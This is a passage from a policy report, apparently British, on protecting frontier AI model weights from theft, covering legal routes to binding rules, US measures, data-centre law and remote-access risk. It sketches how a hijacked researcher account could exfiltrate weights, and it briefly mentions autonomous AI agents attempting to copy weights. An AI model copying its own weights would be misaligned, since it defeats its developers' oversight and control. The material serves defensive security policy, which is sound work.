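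One concern about binding requirements is their effect on small companies. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees say that the rules for classified work and defence cyber security keep them out of government contracting, because they have no security team and the costs recur every year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can afford security teams, so a rule limited to the most advanced models would spare most British start-ups. But if the rule covered only the companies that trained those models, it would miss a small testing company that holds a copy of the weights. It would make more sense to apply the duty to anyone who holds the weights.

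The study shows fairly clearly that companies often fail to do what they promise when nobody checks. It can't establish which kind of scheme works best, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were and spoke to relatively few current employees of AI laboratories.

### Three legal routes to a binding rule

A laboratory with no classified contract is the real test of any binding rule in Britain, because the existing system doesn't reach it.

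#### A classified contract

The government could offer each laboratory classified work that required clearance for its London site. This needs no new law, but a laboratory could turn down the work, and even a cleared laboratory would have to protect its own models only if the contract named them.

In a better version, ministers could refuse to buy ordinary AI services from any developer that didn't protect its model weights to an agreed standard, even if the work involved nothing above OFFICIAL. Mitch and colleagues suggest something similar for US federal purchases. Because the condition would apply to the company rather than to particular documents, it could cover the weights of the company's main model. A laboratory could still decline, and one with customers worldwide might decide that British government work wasn't worth the trouble.

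#### Critical national infrastructure

Critical national infrastructure means the facilities and systems that the country depends on, such as power stations and water supplies. Ministers could add the laboratories to this category without any contract, as they did with data centres in September 2024. This would bring closer attention from NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre, but would not by itself create legal duties.

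Those duties come from separate laws, such as the cyber security rules that have covered essential services since 2018. Smith suggests that under the new bill a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. That might bring a laboratory with no classified contract under some binding rules.

These laws mainly exist to keep services running. If a thief copied a model's weights, customers could still use the model. A laboratory could therefore have excellent protection against power cuts and ransomware and still be easy to steal from. Infrastructure rules would help protect the weights only if regulators made them cover model theft.

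#### A new statute

An Act of Parliament is the only one of the three routes that could plainly require a laboratory to protect its own weights whether or not it wanted government work. Nobody seems to have drafted this duty in public, so the following is a reconstruction that borrows from site clearance, Hassabis's list and the RAND scheme. A company that held a frontier model's weights in Britain, or let staff in Britain copy them, might have to:

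- get official approval for a plan to protect them
- put a senior person in Britain in charge of the plan
- vet everyone who could copy the weights
- report a suspected theft within 72 hours, or sooner

The Act could also name a department to sponsor the vetting, because no department can now vouch for a commercial researcher.

Britain already has binding security requirements for nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, an operator needs an approved security plan for its site even if the government buys nothing from it. The regulations also cover people who hold sensitive nuclear information elsewhere. Nuclear material is much easier to define and count than AI models, but the precedent shows that Parliament can protect dangerous assets in private hands without making them government secrets.

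If Parliament capped fines at 2% of revenue, an example from the RAND study, and counted only DeepMind Technologies, the maximum fine would be about £26 million, based on the company's 2024 research income. This is small compared with the value of Gemini, so the cap would have to be based on the whole group's revenue. Enforcing a larger fine against the American parent could then draw in the US government.

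Parliament would also have to choose who enforced the Act. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The American health privacy scheme shows the risk of giving the job to a body without the staff to do it.

### The main objections

#### Staff and projects could move abroad

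A laboratory could respond to a British rule by keeping its model weights out of Britain and moving the researchers who need them to California. Spies would then have less to steal in London, but Britain would lose jobs, tax revenue and some of its influence over how companies build the models.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The figure for the European Union, which has a binding AI law, was 11%. The difference is small enough to suggest that regulation doesn't make companies abandon a market. But these figures cover product launches, not where researchers work, and moving a research team is much easier than giving up a country's customers.

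The companies have reasons to stay, since they came to London largely for its researchers and have taken on expensive offices. The UK government could give them another through its *Secure AI infrastructure* programme, which funds research into protecting model weights and aims to make Britain a trusted place to develop and run frontier AI. If the programme produced tools that the laboratories wanted, they might accept inspections more readily. A modest rule that came with useful help would probably drive few people away, but requiring every researcher to get Developed Vetting might drive away many.

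#### Research would slow down

Binding requirements would probably slow research somewhat, because researchers work faster when they can copy, change and share models without asking permission. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned in October against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

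If a rule applied only to the most dangerous models, most researchers could carry on much as before. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that laboratories list the models they use internally and give stronger protection to any that pose more risk than their best public model. These might include a version without safeguards that staff use for testing, or one trained to be better at hacking. The essay also recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work, which seems wise because people tend to find ways around controls that make their jobs impossible.

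#### The rule might protect the wrong thing

The hardest objection to answer is that a law protecting buildings would miss weights in a distant data centre, while a law protecting weights would miss a training method that a researcher could memorise. Detailed rules also become outdated, as the chemical standards did, and security experts told Mitch and colleagues that companies can end up ticking boxes instead of thinking about threats.

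Parliament could instead set an outcome, such as preventing a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights, and let each company decide how to achieve it. The regulator would then approve each company's plan and test it. The law could require the plan to cover training methods, though no plan could stop a researcher from remembering them.

Checking whether a laboratory has achieved a security outcome is harder than checking a list of locks and passwords. Inspectors would have to understand the laboratory's systems well enough to judge whether a convincing plan would work, and many of the officials with that expertise are at AISI. ControlAI's proposal might give them the job, which would make use of their expertise, but companies might then become less willing to show AISI the weaknesses they now share voluntarily.

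## The case for leaving security to the American parent and Washington

Even if a British regulator had every power it wanted, the people who decide how a laboratory guards its models would probably still work in California. One response is to leave security to the American parent companies and the US government. Nobody seems to have set out this view in full, but its main arguments are fairly easy to reconstruct.

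### Why a British layer might add little

A company that trains one model for worldwide use has good reason to protect it with one security system. When a researcher at King's Cross wants to copy an unreleased model to new machines, the request probably goes through software that a central security team designed, and perhaps to an approver in San Francisco. If a British regulator wanted a different procedure, the company could change it for everyone or build a separate one for London. A separate procedure would need its own accounts and exceptions, creating gaps between systems of the kind attackers often exploit.

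Extra British security might also be in the wrong place, because a thief can copy the weights from whichever site is least secure.

Washington also has power over the parent companies that Britain cannot match. It buys their services, controls what they export, and can order its own contractors to stop using their products. In June 2026 a letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the letter as direct evidence of the control the US can exert over any AI laboratory.

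A laboratory that answered to two governments would also face two sets of inspections, two deadlines for reporting a theft and perhaps two background checks on the same researcher. Google could easily afford this, but its security staff would spend some of their time explaining the same defences to both governments.

These arguments are fairly convincing for central computer systems and much less so for people and buildings. A security team in California can block a suspicious download in London within seconds, but it can't easily find out that a foreign intelligence officer has befriended a researcher there. The FBI has no police powers in London, so MI5 and the British police would have to deal with that officer, whichever government set the laboratory's rules. The main disagreement is about whether Britain should also be able to give the company orders.

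### How American contractor rules treat a British subsidiary

The rules of the National Industrial Security Program, the American counterpart of List X, are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, runs the programme for the military and many other departments.

British clearance applies to one site, but the American approval applies to a company as a legal entity. It is formally an entity eligibility determination, although many people still call it a facility clearance. A company can hold one without keeping any classified documents, and the agency separately approves the places where a company wants to store them.

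An applicant must have a genuine need for access, be organised under American law and be located in the US or its territories. Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official must all be US citizens with clearance. DeepMind Technologies Limited, OpenAI UK Ltd and Anthropic Limited are British companies, so none could qualify. They couldn't rely on an American parent's approval either, because each legal entity needs its own.

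The rules also define any company organised under foreign law as a "foreign interest", even if an American company owns all of it. An American applicant must declare whether it owns 10% or more of such a company. Owning one doesn't normally prevent approval, since many American defence firms have foreign subsidiaries. But Google's London research company is a foreign interest under the programme, so the American side must keep it away from classified material unless officials have authorised a transfer.

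An American parent might not come under the programme itself. If a laboratory created a small American subsidiary for classified work, the parent could formally exclude itself from the subsidiary's classified information instead of getting its own approval. The subsidiary might then have guarded rooms and vetted staff, while the parent, which trains the models and decides who can copy the weights, had neither.

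The programme's limits are even clearer abroad. An American contractor's employees may store classified material overseas only in places the US government controls. An engineer on secondment to King's Cross couldn't lock a SECRET file in the office safe and would have to leave it at a site such as the US embassy or an American military base. If the Pentagon wanted the London office to hold the file, the request would have to go through the two governments, and the British Industry Security Assurance Centre would be responsible for the site. So for classified work in London, the American rules depend on the British system and can't replace it.

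An approved company must run a programme to detect insiders who threaten classified material, and must report suspicious approaches made to its cleared staff. These practices may spread to the rest of the company, but, as in Britain, the rules don't cover its own commercial models.

### What the newer American measures cover

In 2026 the US government introduced three measures aimed at frontier models themselves, and the companies agreed to cooperate with them.

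CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI tests models before and after release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers often supply models with weakened or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The notice doesn't mention any duty on the companies to protect their weights or offices.

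The second measure is President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, decides, based on classified tests, which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

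The order deals with security mainly while the government has access to a model, when it requires suitable protection against hackers, insiders and leaks. It requires no such protection for the company's own copies, including any in London. The order's stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, but its section on crime tells prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers. That priority wouldn't cover an employee who copied the weights onto a drive without using AI.

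Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Ten days later the commerce secretary sent his letter to Anthropic, which RUSI took as a reminder that a government can also compel what companies offer voluntarily.

The third measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed along with OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection, none of which concerns theft of the model. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks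 them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the work.

| Measure | What companies do | Legal force | Protection of weights or sites | Reach in London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Let US officials test models before and after release | Voluntary | None in CAISI's notice | Models that London staff helped to build, but not their offices |
| Executive order of 2 June | May offer the government early access to models with strong hacking ability | Voluntary | Applies to the government's access | Models from any office, but no duties for London sites |
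| White House accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary | None in the four layers | Probably the whole group's controls, including London |

These measures are relevant to London because the companies develop some of their models there. An American official could test a version of Gemini that researchers at King's Cross had helped to train, but not ask who in London could copy the model.

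The accord could become more useful if the companies, which have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, asked the outside auditors to check protection against theft as well. One audit could then cover California and London without any British law. However, the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists self-policing in a summary of the terms, so at present leaving the security of weights to Washington largely means leaving it to the companies.

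Washington also has its own priorities. The June order directs officials to help American hospitals, banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. If someone stole a model from London and used it to attack the NHS, American agencies would probably want to help, but they would put American hospitals first.

### When Washington falls out with a laboratory

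Relying on Washington is riskier when it is in a dispute with the company. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, allowing it to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

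British officials reportedly saw the dispute as a chance to attract more of Anthropic's business. Press reports in April described proposals that included a larger London office and a second stock market listing in the city. Anthropic announced its new London offices the same month, though it may have planned them before the dispute. The reported offers were about jobs and investment, and they gave Britain no new say in how Anthropic protects its models. If they worked, a foreign intelligence service would have more researchers in London to approach.

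Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with its claim that the company might sabotage Pentagon systems. Her permanent injunction still blocks that designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

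On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will interfere with a system, but the appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk from "any person". The court held that the government didn't have to show malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

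Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer call such requests long shots, but think this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the California court disagreed.

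The upheld designation can also affect companies in London. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns businesses inside and outside the US to check whether they use Anthropic's products in work for the American government. A British firm that makes parts under a Pentagon contract and uses Claude to check its software might receive a written order to stop. But the designation covers what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, and doesn't require Anthropic to change how it guards its weights.

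The dispute is therefore weaker evidence against relying on Washington than it first appears. Officials and engineers evidently kept talking during the legal fight. The government kept using Anthropic's model for official work, and Anthropic still welcomed the June order. RUSI reports that Trump later said the company was no longer a national security threat.

It would be risky to assume that this will always happen. If Anthropic found signs of a break-in at its London office while the US government was arguing in court that the company was a danger to national security, its lawyers might wait a few days before telling Washington, for fear that a frank report would become evidence against it. A separate line to MI5 or the National Cyber Security Centre would be valuable then, even if Britain never inspected anything.

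### Google DeepMind's divided position

The argument for leaving security to the American parent company is easier to accept for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and far more staff there who know how its models work.

American officials already treat Google DeepMind as an American laboratory. CAISI's notice lists it among "leading U.S. AI labs", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord for the whole company. Britain's own memorandum with Google DeepMind is with Google LLC in California, so on paper both governments deal with the American owner.

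Leaving security to the American parent makes sense for the model weights, which Google can restrict from California, but less sense for training methods that London researchers know by heart. A foreign intelligence service seeking one of these methods would probably look for one of those researchers in London.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could create another problem for Google. If the ability to influence a model during training can make its developer a supply chain risk, a Pentagon official might argue that Gemini carries extra risk because foreign nationals in London help to train it. The case didn't involve that argument, and a court might reject it. Google might still respond by moving sensitive work to California, which would reduce both the risk in London and DeepMind's importance.

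A sensible division of work would leave the central computer systems to Google and give British agencies a larger role in protecting the London staff and buildings. NPSA reviews, MI5 briefings and a promise to report suspected thefts to both governments at once would avoid the main drawback of a British layer, which is that Google would have to build a second security system.

Britain has some leverage to get such promises, since Google has spent heavily on its King's Cross buildings and employs thousands of people there. But that leverage may shrink, because Google can keep its offices while moving senior jobs elsewhere, as it did in August 2026.

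### The limits of national control

Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey examine a wider version of the problem in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They mainly argue that Britain can no longer assume it will have access to foreign AI models. The US showed in June that it could withdraw them by government order, and both attackers and defenders of computer networks increasingly rely on them. But Britain can't solve this by building competing models of its own, because the US and China have far more money, computers and skilled people.

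The paper makes five recommendations, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026):

- run frontier models locally, so that a foreign government can't simply switch them off
- record the risk of losing access in national risk registers and procurement terms
- negotiate guarantees of access between governments, without relying on commercial contracts
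- invest only in the AI capability that a mid-sized country can afford, especially skilled people
- keep paying for basic cyber security

Rogoyski and Woodward doubt that freely available models would be a complete backup. Many of the best come from China, and the US has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If Washington asked its allies to do the same, one government could control both Britain's main supply and its backup. The paper compares this with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because it could lose access to the American GPS signal.

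RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Rogoyski and Woodward's doubts that a British frontier model is realistic seem reasonable, because the group would need to attract enormous sums to match the American laboratories. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes a choice between joining the expensive race to train the most advanced models and concentrating on using AI widely.

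The paper's evidence on cyberattacks also supports spending on ordinary defences. The National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 per attempt. Yet the real campaigns that Rogoyski and Woodward discuss succeeded through unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that a pound spent fixing such weaknesses in critical infrastructure protects Britain more than a pound spent training an advanced model.

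These recommendations are mainly about keeping access to AI, and none of the five deals with theft from a London laboratory, but they still affect the choice between British and American security. If Britain can't build its own frontier models, it has a strong interest in staying on good terms with the companies and the government that can supply them. That is a reason to avoid a burdensome British security rule that Washington would see as interference. The two governments could instead agree that Britain will help protect the companies' London offices and the US will not cut off access without warning.

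For a frontier model run in Britain to keep working after an American order, though, its weights would have to be on machines that the American developer couldn't switch off. Somebody in Britain would then have to protect those weights, and could hardly leave that to the developer.

Putting the machines in Britain wouldn't be enough either. In Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, Amro Awad says Britain has substantial computing capacity, but foreign cloud providers own most of it and operate it through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. Administrators in another country could therefore still reach the computers inside a well-guarded British data centre.

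## Where the model weights and computers are

Staff can control data centre computers from another country, including US computers from London and British ones from abroad. A Facility Security Clearance covers a single British site, so its value to a laboratory depends on where the model weights are and who can access them. The companies have published only some of this information.

### What the companies run in Britain

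A company saves copies of a model's weights during training in case something goes wrong, then loads the finished weights onto chips in as many data centres as it needs to answer customers. It could train a model in one country and run it in ten others. Announcements about new data centres rarely make clear whether a site will train models or run them for customers.

OpenAI's British plans are the best documented. In September 2025 it announced Stargate UK with the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British builder of AI data centres. *Introducing Stargate UK* said OpenAI would explore using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later, across several sites. The only site it named was Cobalt Park in north-east England, which has about 35 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly. A separate Nscale project in Essex was to use 50 MW for 23,040 Nvidia chips.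 At that rate, 8,000 chips would need about 17 MW and 31,000 about 67 MW, nearly twice Cobalt Park's capacity.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation, but told Quartz (2026) that it would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. In October OpenAI was still exploring the idea but had not taken the chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. Stargate UK therefore gives no reason to think OpenAI's weights are in Britain.

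Some model weights may be in Britain. OpenAI sells its models through Microsoft's cloud, which has British data centres, and since late 2025 OpenAI has let some business customers store their data in the UK. The storage option is only weak evidence that the weights are in Britain, because a customer's conversations could be stored there while the model ran in another country.

Google has more computers of its own in Britain. It opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in 2025, and has sold cloud services from the London area for years. It has reportedly agreed to use capacity at an Nscale site in west London. Google sells Gemini through its cloud, and customers get faster answers from nearby machines, so copies of released Gemini models may well be in these buildings. That doesn't tell us whether Google trains Gemini or keeps unreleased versions in Britain.

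Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon and Google, which both have data centres around London. Any copies of Claude there would be on machines that Amazon or Google operates. ServerNews' *Microsoft отказалась от аренды мощностей в ЦОД Nscale из-за задержек с электроснабжением*, a Russian trade article, reports that Anthropic was expected to be one of Nscale's largest customers when Nscale applied to sell shares in September. But Nscale also has a data centre in Norway, and the article doesn't give the location of Anthropic's capacity.

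The largest training runs probably happen outside Britain, because power in Britain is expensive and new supply is slow to arrive. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for MPs, puts the country's data-centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts and cites a finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the US. Microsoft recently withdrew from the Essex project after grid officials warned that electricity might not arrive until the 2030s. According to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the government has concluded that Britain relies almost entirely on overseas data centres.

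Ministers could ask each company, in confidence, which British buildings hold the weights of an unreleased model and how many people in London can copy any model's weights. They would probably learn more about the value of a British security rule from the answers than from further announcements about data centres.

### What clearance would protect

Even if a government contract named a laboratory's weights, so that clearance applied to them in full, the protection would still vary greatly depending on how the weights were hosted.

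| Arrangement | Site that would need clearance | What clearance would protect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in Britain | The building with the storage machines, which may not be the office | The stored copy, against intruders, unvetted staff and many hackers | Copies in other countries |
| Weights served from Britain | Every British data centre that runs the model | A version for government use on a closed network | The public version, which has to accept questions from outside |
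| London staff with remote access to weights in the US | The London office; British clearance can't cover the American server | Laptops, screens and conversations in the office | The server, and the same accounts when staff use them elsewhere |
| London staff who hold only methods and code | The London office | Papers, meeting rooms and code on machines there | What staff remember, and code on servers elsewhere |

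The existing system works best when the weights are stored in Britain. The Ministry of Defence requires an assessment of a supplier's cyber security as well as its buildings and staff, so a locked room would not be enough if the machine holding the weights were still connected to the internet. ISAC would want to know which engineers could enter the room, what the machine could connect to, and who would notice if someone copied a file.

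The arrangement gets more complicated if the laboratory rents space in a co-location data centre, where one company runs the building and rents parts of it to others. The landlord's guards would control the entrance and the laboratory's engineers would control the machines, so ISAC would have to decide whose premises these were. The landlord might also need clearance as a subcontractor. Even well-run data centres have frequent visitors, including engineers who repair the hardware. The ministry's policy allows such visitors near classified material only if they have the right clearance, need to see it and have official approval.

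Serving a model is much harder to fit into the system. A customer's question goes to a data centre, where a group of chips holding a copy of the weights calculates the answer and sends it back. The weights stay in the building, but the chips need them in usable form, and a popular model needs many such groups. A network that holds SECRET material would normally have no connection to the public internet. Clearance might therefore work for a copy of ChatGPT that only civil servants could use, but OpenAI could hardly run the public version under the same rules.

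If London staff have only methods and code, giving their office security clearance would help a fair amount. Fewer outsiders would see the whiteboards, and a security controller would check who came to meetings. But researchers usually share code through a central system, which may be on servers abroad.

### Why remote access matters most

A researcher at King's Cross tests a model in an American data centre by logging in to a server there from a laptop. The server runs the test and sends back the results, so the weights never enter Britain.

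Keeping the weights on a remote server is safer in one respect than keeping a copy in the office, because a thief who steals a researcher's laptop won't find them on it. But someone who takes control of the laptop or the researcher's account can give the server the same commands the researcher can. If the account has permission to copy weights, the attacker could tell the server to send them to a rented machine in a third country. At ten gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to send, and none of it would pass through London.

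An attacker might do all this, unseen by the guards downstairs, while the researcher was at lunch or using the laptop at home, where the clearance doesn't apply. The Ministry of Defence rarely allows remote work on SECRET material, but a researcher needs only the company's permission to use a commercial model from home.

Remote access is probably also the most common of the four arrangements among researchers who work on the newest models. People who help to build future models, as some of OpenAI's London staff do, could run small experiments on rented British machines, but any experiment involving a full-sized frontier model probably happens wherever the company has the most chips.

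This argument depends on what the accounts allow. A researcher who can send a model questions, change its training settings and read the results, but can't export its weights, is much less useful to a thief. The companies may already limit most staff in London and California this way. If they do, the number of people whose accounts matter might be a few dozen rather than several hundred.

Suppose that one laboratory has a London office that has passed a government inspection, and 500 researchers who can each copy the weights without approval. Another has an ordinary office, but only ten people can copy the weights, and they need a colleague's approval each time. The second laboratory would be much harder to steal from. Its most important defences would be on the American server, which could block large transfers, send weights only to a short list of approved machines, and raise an alarm about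 unusual account activity.

A British law that covered everyone in Britain who could copy the weights would apply to people working on laptops at home, which clearance rules tied to a building do not. But a British inspector would still depend on the American parent company to see how the server holding the weights was set up.

### The government's research on protecting weights

The government has started to look for technical security measures that don't depend on a guarded office. On 29 January 2026 DSIT, AISI and the NCSC published a call for information about their joint programme on secure AI infrastructure, the computers and networks that developers use to build and run advanced models. Developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and universities had until 28 February to reply.

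The UK government listed eight areas that the research might cover:

- **Cross-domain solutions** are controlled gateways between more and less trusted networks. One might let a researcher's command in and a page of results out, but stop a terabyte file.
- **Trusted computing** lets a machine check that its hardware and software are the approved versions, and prove this to another machine before it receives any weights.
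- **Digital rights management** would do for weights roughly what film companies do for films, so that a copied file was useless on an unapproved machine. It would also confirm that a machine was running the right weights.
- **Confidential computing** uses hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it, so that even the person who administers the machine can't read it. Researchers would also try to stop attackers learning secrets from side effects such as timing.
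- **Advanced cryptography** includes ways of calculating with data that stays hidden. These methods are often far too slow for large models, so this is probably the most distant of the eight.
- **Monitoring of fast internal links** would watch the connections between chips, machines and storage for weights moving where they shouldn't.
- **Better records of whole AI systems** would help a company notice unusual behaviour and work out afterwards what an attacker had done.
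- **Defences against attacks through the model's answers** would make it harder to copy a model, or recover its training data, by asking it a great many questions.

Cross-domain gateways and digital rights management would help most in securing remote access. If the server sent out only small, approved results, an attacker with a stolen account could misuse the model but not take it. If the attacker got the weights out anyway, encryption might make them unusable. Confidential computing would help more with models that a laboratory runs on another company's machines, since it would reduce the need to trust that company's administrators.

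This will take time and money. The government asked how much the new methods would slow computing, how soon they could be ready, and which ones a company could add to an existing data centre and which it would have to build in from the start. It also asked who would buy them, since a laboratory short of chips may not want protection that slows them down. The call did not offer funding or contracts, and it set no security standard for the companies.

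Replies were to guide small technical trials in a controlled environment. The government set no date for the trials and said it might publish a short, anonymous summary of its findings. The NCSC and AISI have since taken on related work. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government announced on 12 October that the two bodies were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. It also wanted to find ways for organisations to report near misses. Such reports could help if an agent tried and failed to copy weights, but they won't produce the gateways or encryption that the January call described.

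If the trials succeed, Britain could persuade the companies to use the results in their British data centres, but it couldn't make them do the same in Iowa or Texas. The best hope is that a method good enough to protect weights in Britain would also appeal to their American parent companies, which wouldn't want to maintain two systems.

### How British law treats data centres

Data centres became critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and one effect so far has been to help companies build them. When Epping Forest council approved the Essex project in 2026, its officers cited both the growing importance of data centres as critical infrastructure and a letter from the investment minister.

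The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose legal duties on data centres by adding them to the essential services covered by the cyber security regulations of 2018. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the duties would apply to data centres with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if the operator uses the site only for its own needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce them. Foreign companies providing data centre services in Britain would have the same duties as British ones.

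At the Essex project's rate of power use, 1 MW would run about 460 advanced chips and 10 MW about 4,600. Cobalt Park would easily qualify, and so would most buildings that could serve a popular model. A server room at King's Cross probably wouldn't, although one small machine there could store a complete copy of a frontier model. The thresholds make sense for a law about breakdowns, because a breakdown at a larger data centre usually affects more customers, but they are less suitable for theft, because a copy stolen from a small room is just as useful to a thief.

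The government's case for the change is mostly about outages. The UK government factsheet on data centres describes the cost and disruption of an outage at a hospital trust, and notes that 62% of large businesses rely on data-centre services. But the 2018 regulations define security broadly enough to include keeping data confidential, so Ofcom could tell operators to guard against the theft of weights without another Act.

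A co-location landlord could meet all these duties without controlling who used the laboratory's accounts, because the landlord provides power, cooling and locks while the tenant runs its own software. The rules would fit better where one company ran both the building and the software, as Google does in its own data centres. Microsoft, however, has argued that Parliament should exclude data centres that cloud companies run only to provide their own cloud services. The regulations already cover those services, so including the data centres would give the companies two sets of duties for the same machines.

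The bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords by September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists a minister's letter about it from 30 October. Royal Assent wouldn't bring the data-centre duties into force straight away. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that ministers would first have to make further regulations and write codes of practice, and that operators would get time to prepare.

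Information about a theft would often have to pass between Britain and the United States. Telecompaper reports that, under the government's October amendments, British authorities could share information only with countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Ofcom should therefore be able to warn American officials if it learned that someone had used a British data centre to attack a laboratory.

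A voluntary government scheme may influence companies sooner. The Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October, offers faster grid connections to data centres that the government considers "strategic" and that pass five tests. The security test would require developers to share information with the government and the NCSC, meet cyber standards above the basic level, and provide secure computing for public services such as the NHS. The government hasn't yet settled which data centres count as strategic, according to The Legal 500.

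Ministers could use the security test to ask how a data centre would protect any frontier weights it held. Companies would have a strong reason to answer well, because a faster grid connection might save them several years. Energy costs were one of OpenAI's two reasons for pausing Stargate UK, so it might accept the conditions if the scheme also made power cheaper. A laboratory that kept all its weights in the US would not need to apply, even if many of its London staff could access them.

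## Whether British classification levels match the threat to weights

If ministers wanted the laboratories to protect their weights to a set standard, wherever the machines were, they would have to choose one. Britain already has the markings OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and civil servants know how to apply them. The AI industry tends to use a different scale, five security levels that RAND designed for model weights. If an official asked for "SECRET-level protection" and an engineer replied that the model was at "Security Level 2", neither would know how far apart the two levels were.

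### What each marking assumes

The markings come from the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy*. The August 2024 version still seems to be current, since the government's summary, *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*, still bore that date in April 2026. Officials choose a marking based on how much harm a leak would do and how capable the likely attackers are. Each marking requires a minimum set of controls, which departments can strengthen but not weaken.

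| | OFFICIAL | SECRET | TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a leak | Usually little or none; normally no more than moderate | Serious damage, for example to military operations or critical infrastructure | Exceptionally grave or long-term damage, possibly including deaths |
| Expected attackers | Insiders, activists, competent hackers, criminals, some states | Capable states, state-sponsored groups, some organised criminals, insiders | Advanced hostile states that spend heavily over long periods |
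| People | Basic employment checks | Security Check for regular access | Developed Vetting for regular access |
| Buildings | A single barrier or a lock | Several layers of protection and approved security furniture | Strict control of every movement, with annual counts and spot checks |
| Networks | Commercial products, including cloud services | Dedicated secure networks, usually with local storage | Highly secured dedicated networks and the strongest grade of encryption |

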